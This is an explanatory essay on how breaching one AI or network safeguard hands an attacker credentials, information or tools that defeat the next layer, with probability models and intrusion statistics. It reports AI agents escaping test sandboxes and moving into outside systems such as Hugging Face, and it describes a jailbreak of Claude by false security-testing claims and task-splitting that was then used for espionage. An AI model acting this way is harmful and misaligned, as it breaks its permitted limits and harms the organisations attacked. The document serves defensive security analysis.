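# How breaking one AI safeguard can help an attacker break the next

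## What does it mean for one broken safeguard to help break the next?

Developers of AI systems rarely rely on a single safeguard. They put several in a row, such as a filter, a model trained to refuse, a network barrier and a login, and expect an attacker who gets past one to run into another. Security engineers call this defence in depth. It protects less than it seems to when getting past one safeguard gives the attacker something to use against the next.

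Suppose the key to a building's inner door hangs on a hook just behind the outer door. The owner hires ten locksmiths to attack the outer door, and one gets through. The owner then moves the inner door to a workshop, where ten other locksmiths try it, and again one succeeds. The owner concludes that a burglar has about one chance in a hundred of getting through both doors. But in the building, anyone who gets past the outer door can take the key and open the inner one, so the chance is one in ten. Both tests were sound, but neither could have revealed the hook, because it isn't part of either door.

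### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

The case for layering is still strong. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point to nuclear power, where operators want reliable reactors but also surveillance and emergency plans in case one malfunctions. AI needs layers at least as much, because its individual protections are unreliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, reported that attackers given ten tries at slipping hostile instructions to a leading model still succeeded about half the time.

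The usual illustration comes from accident research, where James Reason compared a system's protections to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions under which that protection fails, and harm gets through only when holes in all the slices line up. Bengio and colleagues use the same comparison for AI. But Reason was explaining accidents. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes a model in which the holes open and close at random, with the emphasis on chance rather than deliberate action. Perneger adds that the familiar version, from 2000, appears to simplify one from 1997 by leaving out the causal pathways. Those pathways matter here because a burglar acts deliberately, and in the building with the hook, getting through one slice opens a hole in the next.

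### Three stacks of AI safeguards

Most people have used a chatbot protected by a stack of safeguards, usually without noticing them. A request passes through an input filter, then reaches a model trained to decline harmful requests, and the answer passes through an output filter before the user sees it. The filters are classifiers, which are models that label a request, an answer or an action as acceptable or not. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes this combination of input filter, trained model and output filter as typical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which sets out the protections for a model with advanced hacking abilities, adds a slower layer behind these three, called offline detection, which looks for abuse outside the live exchange.

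The same document gives a figure for one layer. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it should refuse), Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on the 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals are the inner layer, and the figure doesn't show how well they hold up against someone who has already got past a filter and learned something on the way.

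The safeguards around an AI agent have a different job, which is to limit what it can reach. An agent is a model that runs programs, opens files and browses websites, often for hours without a person directing each step. The main barrier is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep a program or agent from reaching anything outside it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the safeguards that the company now asks outside organisations to build when they test its models' hacking skills. The sandbox has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model. The prompt lists what is in and out of bounds. Testers check the configuration before every evaluation, and a monitor tracks the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity so that a run can be stopped if the agent goes out of bounds.

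Anthropic drew up these practices after three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems from a third party's test environment. Someone had left internet access open by mistake, so the models had no safeguard to defeat. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. Using access left open by mistake still counts as a breach in this report, which uses the word for any way of getting past a safeguard, whether by defeating it or going round it.

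The remaining stack of safeguards protects the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitors. They can also retrain it, and Bengio and colleagues note that people have already retrained many openly released models to disable their safeguards. Most protections for weights are ordinary computer security measures. Anthropic lists several: fewer accounts with standing access to the systems that hold weights, computing clusters that block outbound traffic by default, and internal services that must verify each other's identity before communicating.

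These stacks are connected. Developers run agents on their own infrastructure, and besides the theft of model weights, Anthropic now counts its own models hacking their way out of company systems among the risks its security must address.

### Who the attacker is

The attacker can be a person or an AI model itself. OpenAI plans for malicious people who use a model to do harm, and also for a model that takes unauthorised actions when no malicious user is present. Either can get past one safeguard and use that to help get past the next.

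The agent need not be hostile in any ordinary sense. In a later assessment of its models' unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that the models never stopped trying to solve their exercises, and that in some cases they tried to halt the task. An agent on a hard exercise may look for credentials because they are useful. This is awkward for a defender because the agent starts inside the outer defences, often with a working login it was given for its job, while a human attacker usually starts outside them.

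### What a breach can give away

The gain from a breach is whatever the attacker picks up that they can use on a later safeguard. In an AI stack, a breach can yield access, information or tools, just as a burglar who gets through the front door might find a key, a plan of the alarm system or a crowbar in the hallway.

Access usually takes the form of a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion describes how, in the weeks before it, agents in one evaluation started with a credential that many workloads shared and used a flaw in an internal software server to obtain administrator credentials for that server. An attacker with a valid credential can pass the next identity check even when that check works exactly as its designers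 intended.

Information is a subtler kind of help, since no protection has to be lost. McKenzie and colleagues built a layered chatbot defence and then attacked it in a setting where the attacker could see which part had blocked a failed attempt. If the model itself blocked the request, the attacker knew that the request had passed the input filter, and could leave that part of the attack alone and work on the rest. The researchers call this knowledge critical to their attack's success, and as of July 2025 some live systems still exposed it.

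Tools are things that do work for the attacker. The obvious one is a model that the attacker can run without limits. Someone with a stolen copy can practice attacks on it without being monitored or risking an account ban, then use only the successful ones against the live service. A capable copy may also help directly with the break-in. In expert-led tests, OpenAI's Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to build an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox.

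These categories overlap. A password is also a piece of information, and stolen weights could fit any of the categories. The distinctions are still useful, because securing a stray credential does nothing about a refusal that reveals too much.

### Failures that look similar

Several safeguards can also fail in the same attack without the failure of one helping the attacker break another. People easily confuse this with cases where one failure does help, because both leave a record of one attack that broke several safeguards.

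If both doors have locks of the same make, with the same defect, one trick opens both, with or without the hook. A shared weakness like this can cancel the benefit of layering altogether. Dung and Mai point out that if ten protections each fail one time in ten, and always on the same occasions, the whole stack still fails one time in ten. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely against seven general ways such techniques might fail, including an extreme or sudden jump in AI capability. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical, so it identifies where joint failure is plausible but not how often it would happen.

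A more everyday source of shared weakness is the reuse of one model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software projects in which the same generative model writes the code, defends it and tests it. A flaw that the model tends to miss in one role it will tend to miss in the others, so no stage is well placed to catch it. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that holds, developers who build every layer from the best available model may improve each layer but weaken the stack as a whole.

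In other cases, every layer misses a harmful request because innocent people send nearly the same words every day. This is called common difficulty. McKenzie and colleagues tested an attack that rewords requests to sound harmless. Their best filter held up against it on a set of plainly catastrophic requests but did worse on a set with many dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The researchers think such questions set a minimum for the attack's success rate.

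A thought experiment can tell the cases apart. A new attacker is given whatever a breach of the earlier safeguard yields, and their results against the later safeguard are compared with those of an attacker who has nothing. If the later safeguard fails more often against the first attacker, the breach helped. If the extra help makes no difference and one attack beats both safeguards, the next step is to replace one of them with a safeguard of unrelated design. If the replacement stops the attack, the original pair probably shared a weakness; if it doesn't, the target may just be easy. Real incidents can involve more than one of these cases at once.

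### Why the remedies differ

The standard answer to a shared weakness is diversity. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, recommends layers that rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted part does not defeat them all. In the building, that means using locks from different makers, so that the trick that opened both doors opens only one.

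If one layer stores the credentials for another, an attacker who breaks the first can use them to get through the second, even if different developers built the two layers. The defender has to move the credentials. For example, Anthropic advises testers to keep the credentials for the model's interface outside the sandbox, where an agent that takes over the sandbox will not find them. Moving credentials does not help when two layers share the same flaw.

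Neither remedy helps much with common difficulty, because ten filters of ten different makes will probably all pass the same innocent-looking sentence. Information from outside the sentence might help. OpenAI, for example, has worked on safeguards that use context from across conversations, and its model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that the company considers higher-risk.

Most advice about layered safeguards says they should be independent. In a report after the July intrusion, OpenAI called for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". Controls need to be independent in two ways. They should not share a flaw, and none of them should hold the means of getting past another. A developer can achieve one and miss the other. OpenAI also warned in the report that agents can combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into attack paths that may not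 be apparent when people assess each weakness separately. An audit that looked only for shared flaws would miss a safeguard that, once broken, gives an attacker the means to get past the next.

Using dissimilar filters limits how much a stolen copy of one helps an attacker break the others, though a stolen password would still work. An attacker can practice on the stolen filter, but that practice helps against another filter only to the extent that the two are similar. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which attacks tuned on one model worked on others to the extent that the models shared structure.

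## Why can't the layers' failure rates simply be multiplied?

The building's owner multiplied one in ten by one in ten and got one in a hundred. Multiplying was valid, but the second rate came from locksmiths in a workshop, and the owner needed the rate for burglars who were already in the hallway.

Every layer has a standalone failure rate, which is how often it fails in a test on its own, against an attacker who holds nothing from an earlier breach. It also has a conditional failure rate, which is how often it fails once an attacker has breached the layers before it. The owner wants the joint failure rate, meaning how often every layer fails against the same attack. The chain rule of probability connects these. For three layers it is

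joint failure rate = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given that 1 and 2 failed)

and each further layer adds another factor of the same kind. The rule is exact, and it assumes nothing about how the layers work. Anyone who multiplies standalone rates is putting a standalone rate wherever the rule needs a conditional one. That gives the right answer only if the earlier breaches change nothing about the odds at the later layers.

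A shared weakness or common difficulty makes the layers' failures correlated, but correlation can weaken their combined protection only so much. If breaching one layer gives the attacker something useful, such as a credential, the later layer can become almost useless.

Some risk modellers do account for how one stage of an attack affects the next. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits an AI-assisted cyberattack into tactics, such as getting in, gaining greater rights and moving to other machines. Experts estimate how likely each tactic is to succeed given that the previous one did, and the modellers multiply the estimates. Considering only the previous tactic is safe if no tactic can succeed until all the earlier ones have. It can give wrong results if attackers can skip a tactic, because what they have gained by then depends on which tactics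 they used.

### How far correlation can go

Suppose first that breaching one layer gives the attacker nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint failure rate of two layers that face the same inputs:

joint = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that get past each layer, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is positive if the layers tend to fail on the same attacks, negative if they tend to fail on different ones, and zero if knowing that an attack beat one layer doesn't help predict whether it beat the other. The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged. The square root scales the correlation and is the product of the two layers' standard deviations, since a yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). When ρ is zero, the second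 term vanishes and the formula reduces to p₁ times p₂.

However strongly the layers' failures are correlated, the joint failure rate can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because every attack that beats both layers also beats the stronger one.

Two layers with failure rates of 0.10 and 0.01 can't have a correlation of 1, because layers that always fail together must fail equally often. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the same point when they warn against comparing raw correlations between pairs of layers with different failure rates. For these two layers, the correlation can't exceed about 0.30, and at that maximum the joint rate is exactly 0.01. The formula exceeds this limit only if given a correlation the layers can't have. A correlation of 1, for example, would give a joint rate of about 0.031, three times the limit.

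### When the first breach supplies a credential

A sandbox might fail against 10% of attacks, and a server login behind it against 1%. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.1%, or one attack in a thousand. But if the two layers' failures are as correlated as they can be, every attack that gets past the login also gets past the sandbox, and the joint rate is 1%.

Now suppose that someone has left a credential for the server inside the sandbox. Attackers who take over the sandbox usually find it, so they get past the login 90% of the time. By the chain rule, the probability that an attacker gets past both layers is 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09. That is ninety times the figure from multiplying the layers' failure rates and nine times the highest that correlation alone could produce.

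The 0.09 figure doesn't violate the limit, even though it is well above 0.01, because the 0.01 came from a test on attackers who had no credential. The limit holds only when both rates describe the same attackers in the same circumstances. Suppose testers let every attacker try the login, including those the sandbox had stopped, and let the tenth who got past the sandbox keep whatever they found. The login would fail against 90% of that tenth and 1% of everyone else, which comes to 9.9% overall. The smaller of the two rates would then be 0.099, and 0.09 is within that limit.

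In those results the correlation between the two failures would be about 0.89. An analyst who saw only the totals could easily mistake the stray credential for a shared weakness.

The arithmetic also gives a rough way to detect a gain. Without one, the login's failure rate among attacks that beat the sandbox is highest when every attack that beats the login also beats the sandbox. That rate is then 0.01 ÷ 0.10, or 10%. So if attackers who have escaped the sandbox beat the login much more than 10% of the time, correlation can't be the whole explanation. This assumes that the standalone figures are accurate and that the attackers in the two tests were equally skilled, which takes some care to arrange.

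### More than one attempt

These are rates for a single attempt, and attackers rarely stop at one. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, uses this formula for the chance that at least one attempt gets through everything:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If each of n defences fails with probability p, a single attempt beats them all with probability pⁿ. The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. Lohn concludes that even ten poor defences, each failing 43% of the time, hold the chance of any breach in five attempts to about one in a thousand. Each further defence of the same quality lets the defender withstand more than twice as many attempts at the same risk.

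For layers with unequal rates, the joint failure rate takes the place of pⁿ. The sandbox and the login then give these chances of at least one success:

| Joint failure rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (standalone rates multiplied) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 (worst possible correlation) | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.09 (credential left in the sandbox) | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% |

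The formula assumes that the layers fail independently of each other and that the attempts are independent too. It also uses one average value of p for every defence. Lohn points out that averaging errs on the safe side. It does for the sandbox and the login, whose average failure rate of 0.055 gives about 0.003 when squared, three times the true product of their rates. But if the joint rate is 0.09, that estimate is still about 30 times too low.

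The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and when they aren't, it can be wrong in either direction. Lohn notes that worms and networks of hijacked computers tend to repeat the same attack, so a target that withstands it once will usually withstand it a million times. The formula overstates the danger from such attackers but understates the danger from an adaptive attacker, who studies the safeguards and changes the attack in response.

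Lohn models one such attacker, for whom a defence stays broken once beaten. The attacker can then work on one defence at a time, so the effort for each defence is added rather than multiplied. The expected number of failed attempts is n(1 − p)/p. For the ten weak defences, that is about 13, compared with roughly 4,600 if every attempt had to beat all ten.

Likewise, an attacker who must beat both the sandbox and the login in a single attempt can expect 999 failures first. If the sandbox stays broken, the expected number of failures falls to 108, with 9 at the sandbox and 99 at the login. If the sandbox also contains the login credential, the total is about 9, nearly all of them at the sandbox. Not having to break the sandbox again and finding the credential are separate advantages, and an attacker may get both from one breach.

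### A published correction that leaves out the gain

Designers of layered defences know that multiplying can flatter them, and some adjust for it. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes seven layers for government chatbots and estimates how often an attack spread over a long conversation would beat four of them. The estimated failure rates are 0.30, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05, and their product is 0.00045. Several of these layers depend on understanding what a message means, so an attack that fools one may fool the others. Patil therefore adjusts the product:

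P(correlated) = P(independent)^(1 − ρ) × P(worst layer)^ρ

This ρ is a value the analyst chooses between 0 and 1, not the correlation coefficient from the earlier formula. At 0 the result is the plain product, and at 1 it is the failure rate of the worst layer. Patil calls the method a heuristic and says that the estimates need empirical validation. They also need to be recalculated, because Patil reports a joint failure rate of 8.2% with ρ at 0.7, but the formula gives about 4.3% for those four layers.

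For the sandbox and the login, the worst layer is presumably the sandbox, at 0.10. With the dial at 0.5, the formula gives 0.01, the highest combined failure rate that correlation alone can produce. With the dial at 1, it gives 0.10, ten times that maximum. An analyst could get 0.09 by setting the dial to about 0.98, but would need to know the answer beforehand to choose that setting.

The formula's deeper problem is that it misses the effect of removing the credential from the sandbox. If the two layers are otherwise independent, removing it lowers the joint rate from 0.09 to 0.001. But this changes neither the standalone rates nor how similar the layers are, so the formula gives the same result as before. The formula also ignores the order of the layers. Escaping the sandbox yields a credential for the server, but logging in to the server may yield nothing that helps with the sandbox.

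Patil also derives an upper bound on the joint failure rate from how much of the same information two layers examine, but the bound is too low even for ordinary correlation. With complete overlap and failure rates of 0.10 and 0.01, the bound is about 0.00103, barely above the product of the two rates. But if two filters with these failure rates examine identical features of a message and one is simply stricter, every message that gets past the strict filter also gets past the lax one. They therefore fail together 1% of the time, about ten times the bound.

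### Attack graphs

People who defend computer networks have long dealt with this kind of dependence, usually by using attack graphs, which map the steps open to an attacker. Each step has preconditions, such as being able to reach a machine over the network, and a result, such as control of that machine. The result of one step can be a precondition of the next, so the graph explicitly represents what an attacker gains from a breach.

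An attack graph without probabilities shows which attacks are possible but not which are likely. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) assigns each step the probability that it succeeds when all its preconditions are met. In one example, anyone on the internet can reach a company's web server, but only the web server can reach the database. The attack on the web server succeeds with probability 0.2, and the attack on the database from there succeeds with probability 0.6, so the chance that an attacker compromises the database is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

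That multiplication is correct because the 0.6 already applies to an attacker who controls the web server. A tester who attacked the database directly from the internet would have recorded a failure rate of zero, so the product of the two standalone rates would also have been zero.

Singhal and Ou then add office workstations that can also reach the database. The chance that an attacker compromises the database rises to 0.47. Fixing the web server's flaw lowers it only to 0.43, while fixing the workstations' flaw lowers it to 0.12, with no change to the database itself. Someone who tested each machine separately would have no reason to expect so large a difference.

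A Bayesian attack graph treats each node as a random event whose probability depends on the events leading into it. In *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015) combine these events using two rules. If the attacker needs all the preconditions, the probability is zero when any is missing and otherwise the product of the individual exploits' chances of success. If any one precondition is enough, the probability is the chance that at least one of the available exploits works.

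Three events are enough for the sandbox and the login:

- The attacker takes over the sandbox, with probability 0.10.
- Having done so, the attacker finds the credential, with probability 0.9.
- The attacker gets past the login, with probability 1 if holding the credential and 0.01 if not.

The probability that both safeguards fail is 0.10 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01), or about 0.09. The defender can lower it by leaving fewer working credentials for an attacker to find. If an attacker in the sandbox finds one only one time in twenty, instead of nine times in ten, the probability becomes 0.10 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 0.006. The risk falls by a factor of fifteen, even though the sandbox and the login are only as strong as before.

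The standard version of this model handles stolen access well but doesn't handle attackers' learning well. Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that exploiting a flaw on one machine doesn't change the odds of exploiting the same or a similar flaw on another, and that attackers don't improve during an attack. They describe such assumptions as common in the field. Unless someone extends the model, its graph can include a stolen password but not practice or a clue about which filter blocked the last attempt. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that attackers who have found one way to move between machines may reuse it, making their later moves more likely to succeed. The modellers still ask experts for a single figure covering all such moves, accepting less accuracy to keep the model simple.

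### Where the numbers come from

Even a well-drawn graph needs a probability for every step, and these are hard to find. Many modellers start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard for rating the severity of software flaws. Singhal and Ou convert its attack complexity ratings of "high", "medium" and "low" into success rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) also derives its probabilities from complexity ratings. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that people use the scores because they lack better indicators. A "low" complexity rating is a reason to expect an attack to succeed often, but it isn't evidence that the success rate is 0.9.

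Some steps depend on people. In the workstation example, Singhal and Ou put the chance that a careless employee visits a malicious website at 0.8, and say the tool's user must supply that figure. They suggest getting it from a multiple-choice survey of the system's administrators.

Asking experts is the other main method, and it is slow. For the AI-misuse models, researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single ransomware scenario, each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. The researchers had considered using full attack trees, which lay out every route an attacker might take, but feared that these might require more estimates than they could collect.

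A brute-force calculation over 40 events would need about 8,000 gigabytes of memory, according to Muñoz-González and colleagues, but their methods use the graph's structure to handle hundreds of events. The rough inputs are a bigger problem than the computation, and they make the results more reliable for comparing two fixes than for stating the absolute risk. Even if most of the numbers were far off, removing the credential would still help more than a modest improvement to the login, but the figure of 0.006 would no longer hold.

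### When multiplying is good enough

Multiplying the failure rates is a fair approximation when breaching one layer gives the attacker nothing that helps against the next, the layers fail on largely unrelated attacks, and the rates were measured on attacks like those the system will face. These conditions might hold for a batch of fixed prompts, each sent once by someone who never sees the results, if the filters are different enough. They almost certainly wouldn't all hold for a persistent attacker inside a company's network.

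A slight dependence between layers raises their joint failure rate by a larger proportion when the layers are strong. If two layers each fail half the time, a correlation of 0.03 raises the joint rate by only about 3%. For the sandbox and the login, the same correlation nearly doubles it. The joint rate is also about twice the product if just one sandbox breach in a hundred gives the attacker a working credential. Developers whose layers have the lowest individual failure rates therefore have the most reason to check how those layers depend on each other.

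Multiplying the failure rates can also overstate the risk. If two filters fail on entirely different attacks, no attack beats both. Even where the product is too low, a second layer is worth having as long as it stops something that the first lets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed caution that layers in live systems run in sequence and one may alter the input before the next receives it, so even correlations measured on identical inputs may not predict how the layers behave together.

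Multiplying the failure rates can still be a useful first check on a design. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) multiply rates based on invented but plausible detection rates. A hostile instruction typed directly by a user gets past the model 40% of the time, the input filter 30% and the output filter 50%, so it gets past all three 6% of the time. A request for documents that the user has no right to see passes all three every time, so these layers add no protection against it even if their failures are independent. Only access control on the documents themselves stops it.

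Darapaneni and colleagues also describe cases where their arithmetic fails. One is when layers share a weakness, such as missing attacks written in the same language. Another involves a design in which one model reads untrusted documents and passes a summary to a second model, which can take actions. On their invented figures, this design cuts the success rate of instructions hidden in documents from 42% to 4.2%. But if an attacker gets a hostile instruction into the summary, it reaches the model that can act, and they say this reduces the whole architecture to a single layer.

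## What do computer-network intrusions show about one breach leading to another?

Company networks offer the longest record of one breach leading to another, because investigators have spent decades tracing how intruders got from the first machine to the last. The cases show what intruders gain from a breach and, less clearly, how often they use what they gain. They also reveal a gap in the best-known model of an intrusion, which treats an attack as a chain of steps that the defender can stop at any point.

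### The kill chain

The model comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Its subject is well-funded, trained groups whose intrusion campaigns last for years. The paper argues that the usual tools, such as antivirus software and cleaning up after a successful break-in, no longer suffice against them. It divides an intrusion into seven stages and calls the sequence a kill chain, a military term:

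1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and chooses targets, for example by collecting staff email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs malicious software into something deliverable, such as an office document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, often as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs on the target's computer.
5. Installation: the code sets up a way for the attacker to come back.
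6. Command and control: the compromised computer contacts a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can now send it instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, usually copying data.

Each stage of an intrusion depends on the ones before it, so a defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one stage. If the mail filter misses a malicious attachment, the attack still fails if the computer blocks the code from running or the network stops it from contacting the attacker's server. This is more hopeful than the usual complaint among security people that the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

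The claim is correct for a single pass through the stages. An attacker with a 50% chance of passing each of the seven stages gets through all of them once in 128 attempts, on average.

### Where attackers leave the chain

The figure of one in 128 assumes that a failure at any stage sends the attacker back to the beginning. If the attacker doesn't have to repeat stages they have already beaten, as in Lohn's model of an adaptive attacker, they need only about 14 tries on average to complete all seven. Blocking an attacker's email stops that attempt, but the attacker can send a different email the next day. Hutchins and colleagues expected attackers to return, and much of their advice concerns what defenders can learn from each attempt.

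Attackers can also skip stages. Someone with a stolen password can log in without sending a malicious document or running malicious code on anyone's computer. Blocking every harmful attachment wouldn't stop them. Unlike a single chain, an attack graph can show these alternative routes.

The seven stages mostly describe getting into one computer and controlling it, and their most important omission is what the attacker does next. Hutchins and colleagues mention intruders who use that computer to reach others, but only in the last stage, as one of several things an attacker might want. In a large network, moving between computers can be most of the attacker's work. The attacker may repeat the later stages many times, keeping whatever they have already found.

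Attackers may start with access that another group has already gained. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates intrusions, found that 10% of cases with a known point of entry began with a foothold that a different group had established. Similarly, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that built on the progress a different model had made against the same system, which saved time and money.

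Failed attempts can also be useful later. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, most of the AI agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, but the agents went back to earlier leads after reaching dead ends, according to The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026).

### How one login leads to a stronger one

Lateral movement means going from one compromised system to others, often with credentials found on the first. Privilege escalation means turning limited rights on a system into greater ones. The two often happen together, as in this made-up but ordinary case.

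Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment, and an attacker takes over the employee's laptop. A support technician logged in to that laptop last week to fix a printer, and a copy of the technician's credential is still on it. The company's file server accepts connections only from inside the company's network, and only listed users can log in. The attacker can now meet both requirements by connecting from the laptop and using the technician's credential.

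The file server also runs a backup program. The program has to copy files from every machine, so it uses an administrator's credential stored on the server. The attacker uses that credential to get into the account server, which requires administrator access. The account server holds everyone's logins and controls what each person can open, so the attacker can now create accounts and reset passwords that every other system that relies on it for logins will accept.

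Each of these logins worked as designed. The file server may stop nearly every attacker who targets it on its own, but it will let in nearly every attacker who is using the laptop with the technician's login.

Investigators usually describe such steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK distinguishes tactics, which are the attacker's aims, from techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The tactics can come in any order. Taking the technician's credential from the laptop serves the tactic "Credential Access". The technique is "OS Credential Dumping" if the operating system was holding the credential, or "Unsecured Credentials" if someone had left it in a file. Using the credential on the file server is "Valid Accounts", and the connection falls under "Remote Services", a technique for lateral movement.

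A single technique can serve several tactics. ATT&CK lists Valid Accounts under initial access, persistence, privilege escalation and defence evasion, because a stolen login can let an attacker in, let them back in after someone removes their software, give them greater rights and make their activity look like an employee's. One stolen credential may therefore overcome what a defender had counted as four separate obstacles.

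Real cases can involve more steps than the made-up one. In 2025 a group that Mandiant calls UNC6395 broke into a software provider and stole many of its customers' authentication tokens. The group used the tokens to enter the customers' systems, where it downloaded their code and searched it for more credentials and keys. Each theft gave the group the means to commit another, in organisations that the original provider did not run.

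Besides credentials, a breach can give an attacker the trust that other people and systems place in an account. Another group, UNC3203, got into an organisation's email system and then sent phishing messages from it to people inside and outside the organisation. A mail filter or a wary employee may treat a message from a colleague's real account more leniently than one from a stranger.

### How often intruders do this

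The best recent figures depend heavily on which part of the intrusion they describe. Mandiant found that attackers got in with stolen credentials in 9% of its 2025 investigations, down from 16% in 2024. Software flaws were the most common way in, at 32% of cases with a known entry point. These figures cover only how attackers got in, so on their own they could make stolen credentials look like a minor and shrinking problem.

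But these figures cover only the first entry, and even there they leave out some stolen credentials. Mandiant counts voice phishing separately, at 11%, though callers often want a password or a password reset. The shares also differ for cloud systems. In Mandiant's cloud cases, as summarized by SecurityWeek, stolen credentials account for 16% of entries and software flaws for only 6%.

For the gain from a breach, what matters more is what intruders do once inside. Mandiant also classifies its 2025 cases by ATT&CK technique:

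| Technique | What the attacker does | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Services | Logs in to another machine through a service such as remote desktop | 30.6% |
| Valid Accounts | Uses the credentials of a real account | 17.0% |
| OS Credential Dumping | Takes credentials that the operating system holds | 13.6% |
| Unsecured Credentials | Finds credentials left in files, settings or command histories | 10.4% |
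| Use Alternate Authentication Material | Presents a token or a scrambled form of a password instead of the password | 6.3% |
| Credentials from Password Stores | Takes credentials from browsers, password managers or vaults | 6.1% |

The rows can't be added to give a total, because one intrusion may involve several techniques, but they do set limits. At least 31% of the cases involved lateral movement, since Remote Services alone was used in that share. If no case involved more than one of the lateral-movement techniques that Mandiant lists, the share would be about 39%. The same reasoning puts the share with some attempt to obtain credentials between 14% and 47%, which is too wide a range to be very useful.

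The classification also has gaps, so 17% probably understates how often attackers use real accounts. ATT&CK describes Remote Services as a technique in which the attacker logs in with a valid account, yet Mandiant records Valid Accounts in barely half as many cases as Remote Services, so its analysts evidently don't always note both.

Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of the cases the security company investigated. This doesn't contradict Mandiant's 9%, because "identity weakness" is a far broader category than a stolen credential at the point of entry. It can include an account with too many rights, or a login that didn't require a second proof of identity when it should have. Palo Alto Networks also says that attackers increasingly log in with stolen credentials and tokens and use them to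 gain greater rights and move laterally, but the 90% figure doesn't measure how often they do so.

### Whose cases these are

Both companies' figures come from their own investigations. Mandiant's draw on more than 500,000 hours of work and, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), cover its consulting arm's investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. The smallest percentages rise in steps of about a quarter of a point, which implies roughly 400 cases. High-tech and financial companies were the most common clients. Both firms sell security products, which gives them some reason to emphasise the problems those products address.

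The more serious bias is that firms like Mandiant rarely see intrusions that end at the first machine, because those are easy to deal with. Suppose attackers infect 100 laptops and move on to other machines from five of them. The owners wipe the other 95 themselves and call in an investigator for the five. The investigator will find lateral movement in every case, although only 5% of the infections led to it.

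Mandiant's 31% is the share of serious, investigated intrusions that involved lateral movement. A designer of layered safeguards wants to know how often a breach of the first machine leads to a breach of the next, which requires also counting the attackers who failed to get past the first machine. Incident reports can't provide that rate, however many cases they cover.

The figures could understate how common lateral movement is in Mandiant's cases. Mandiant found that attackers had removed traces of their activity in about a quarter of them, and a login with a real password may leave little that looks suspicious.

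### An espionage campaign that used Claude

AI agents can now do most of this work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

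The operators first had to get past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. They said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was doing defensive testing. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Once they had breached this safeguard, they used Claude to attack the safeguards of other organisations.

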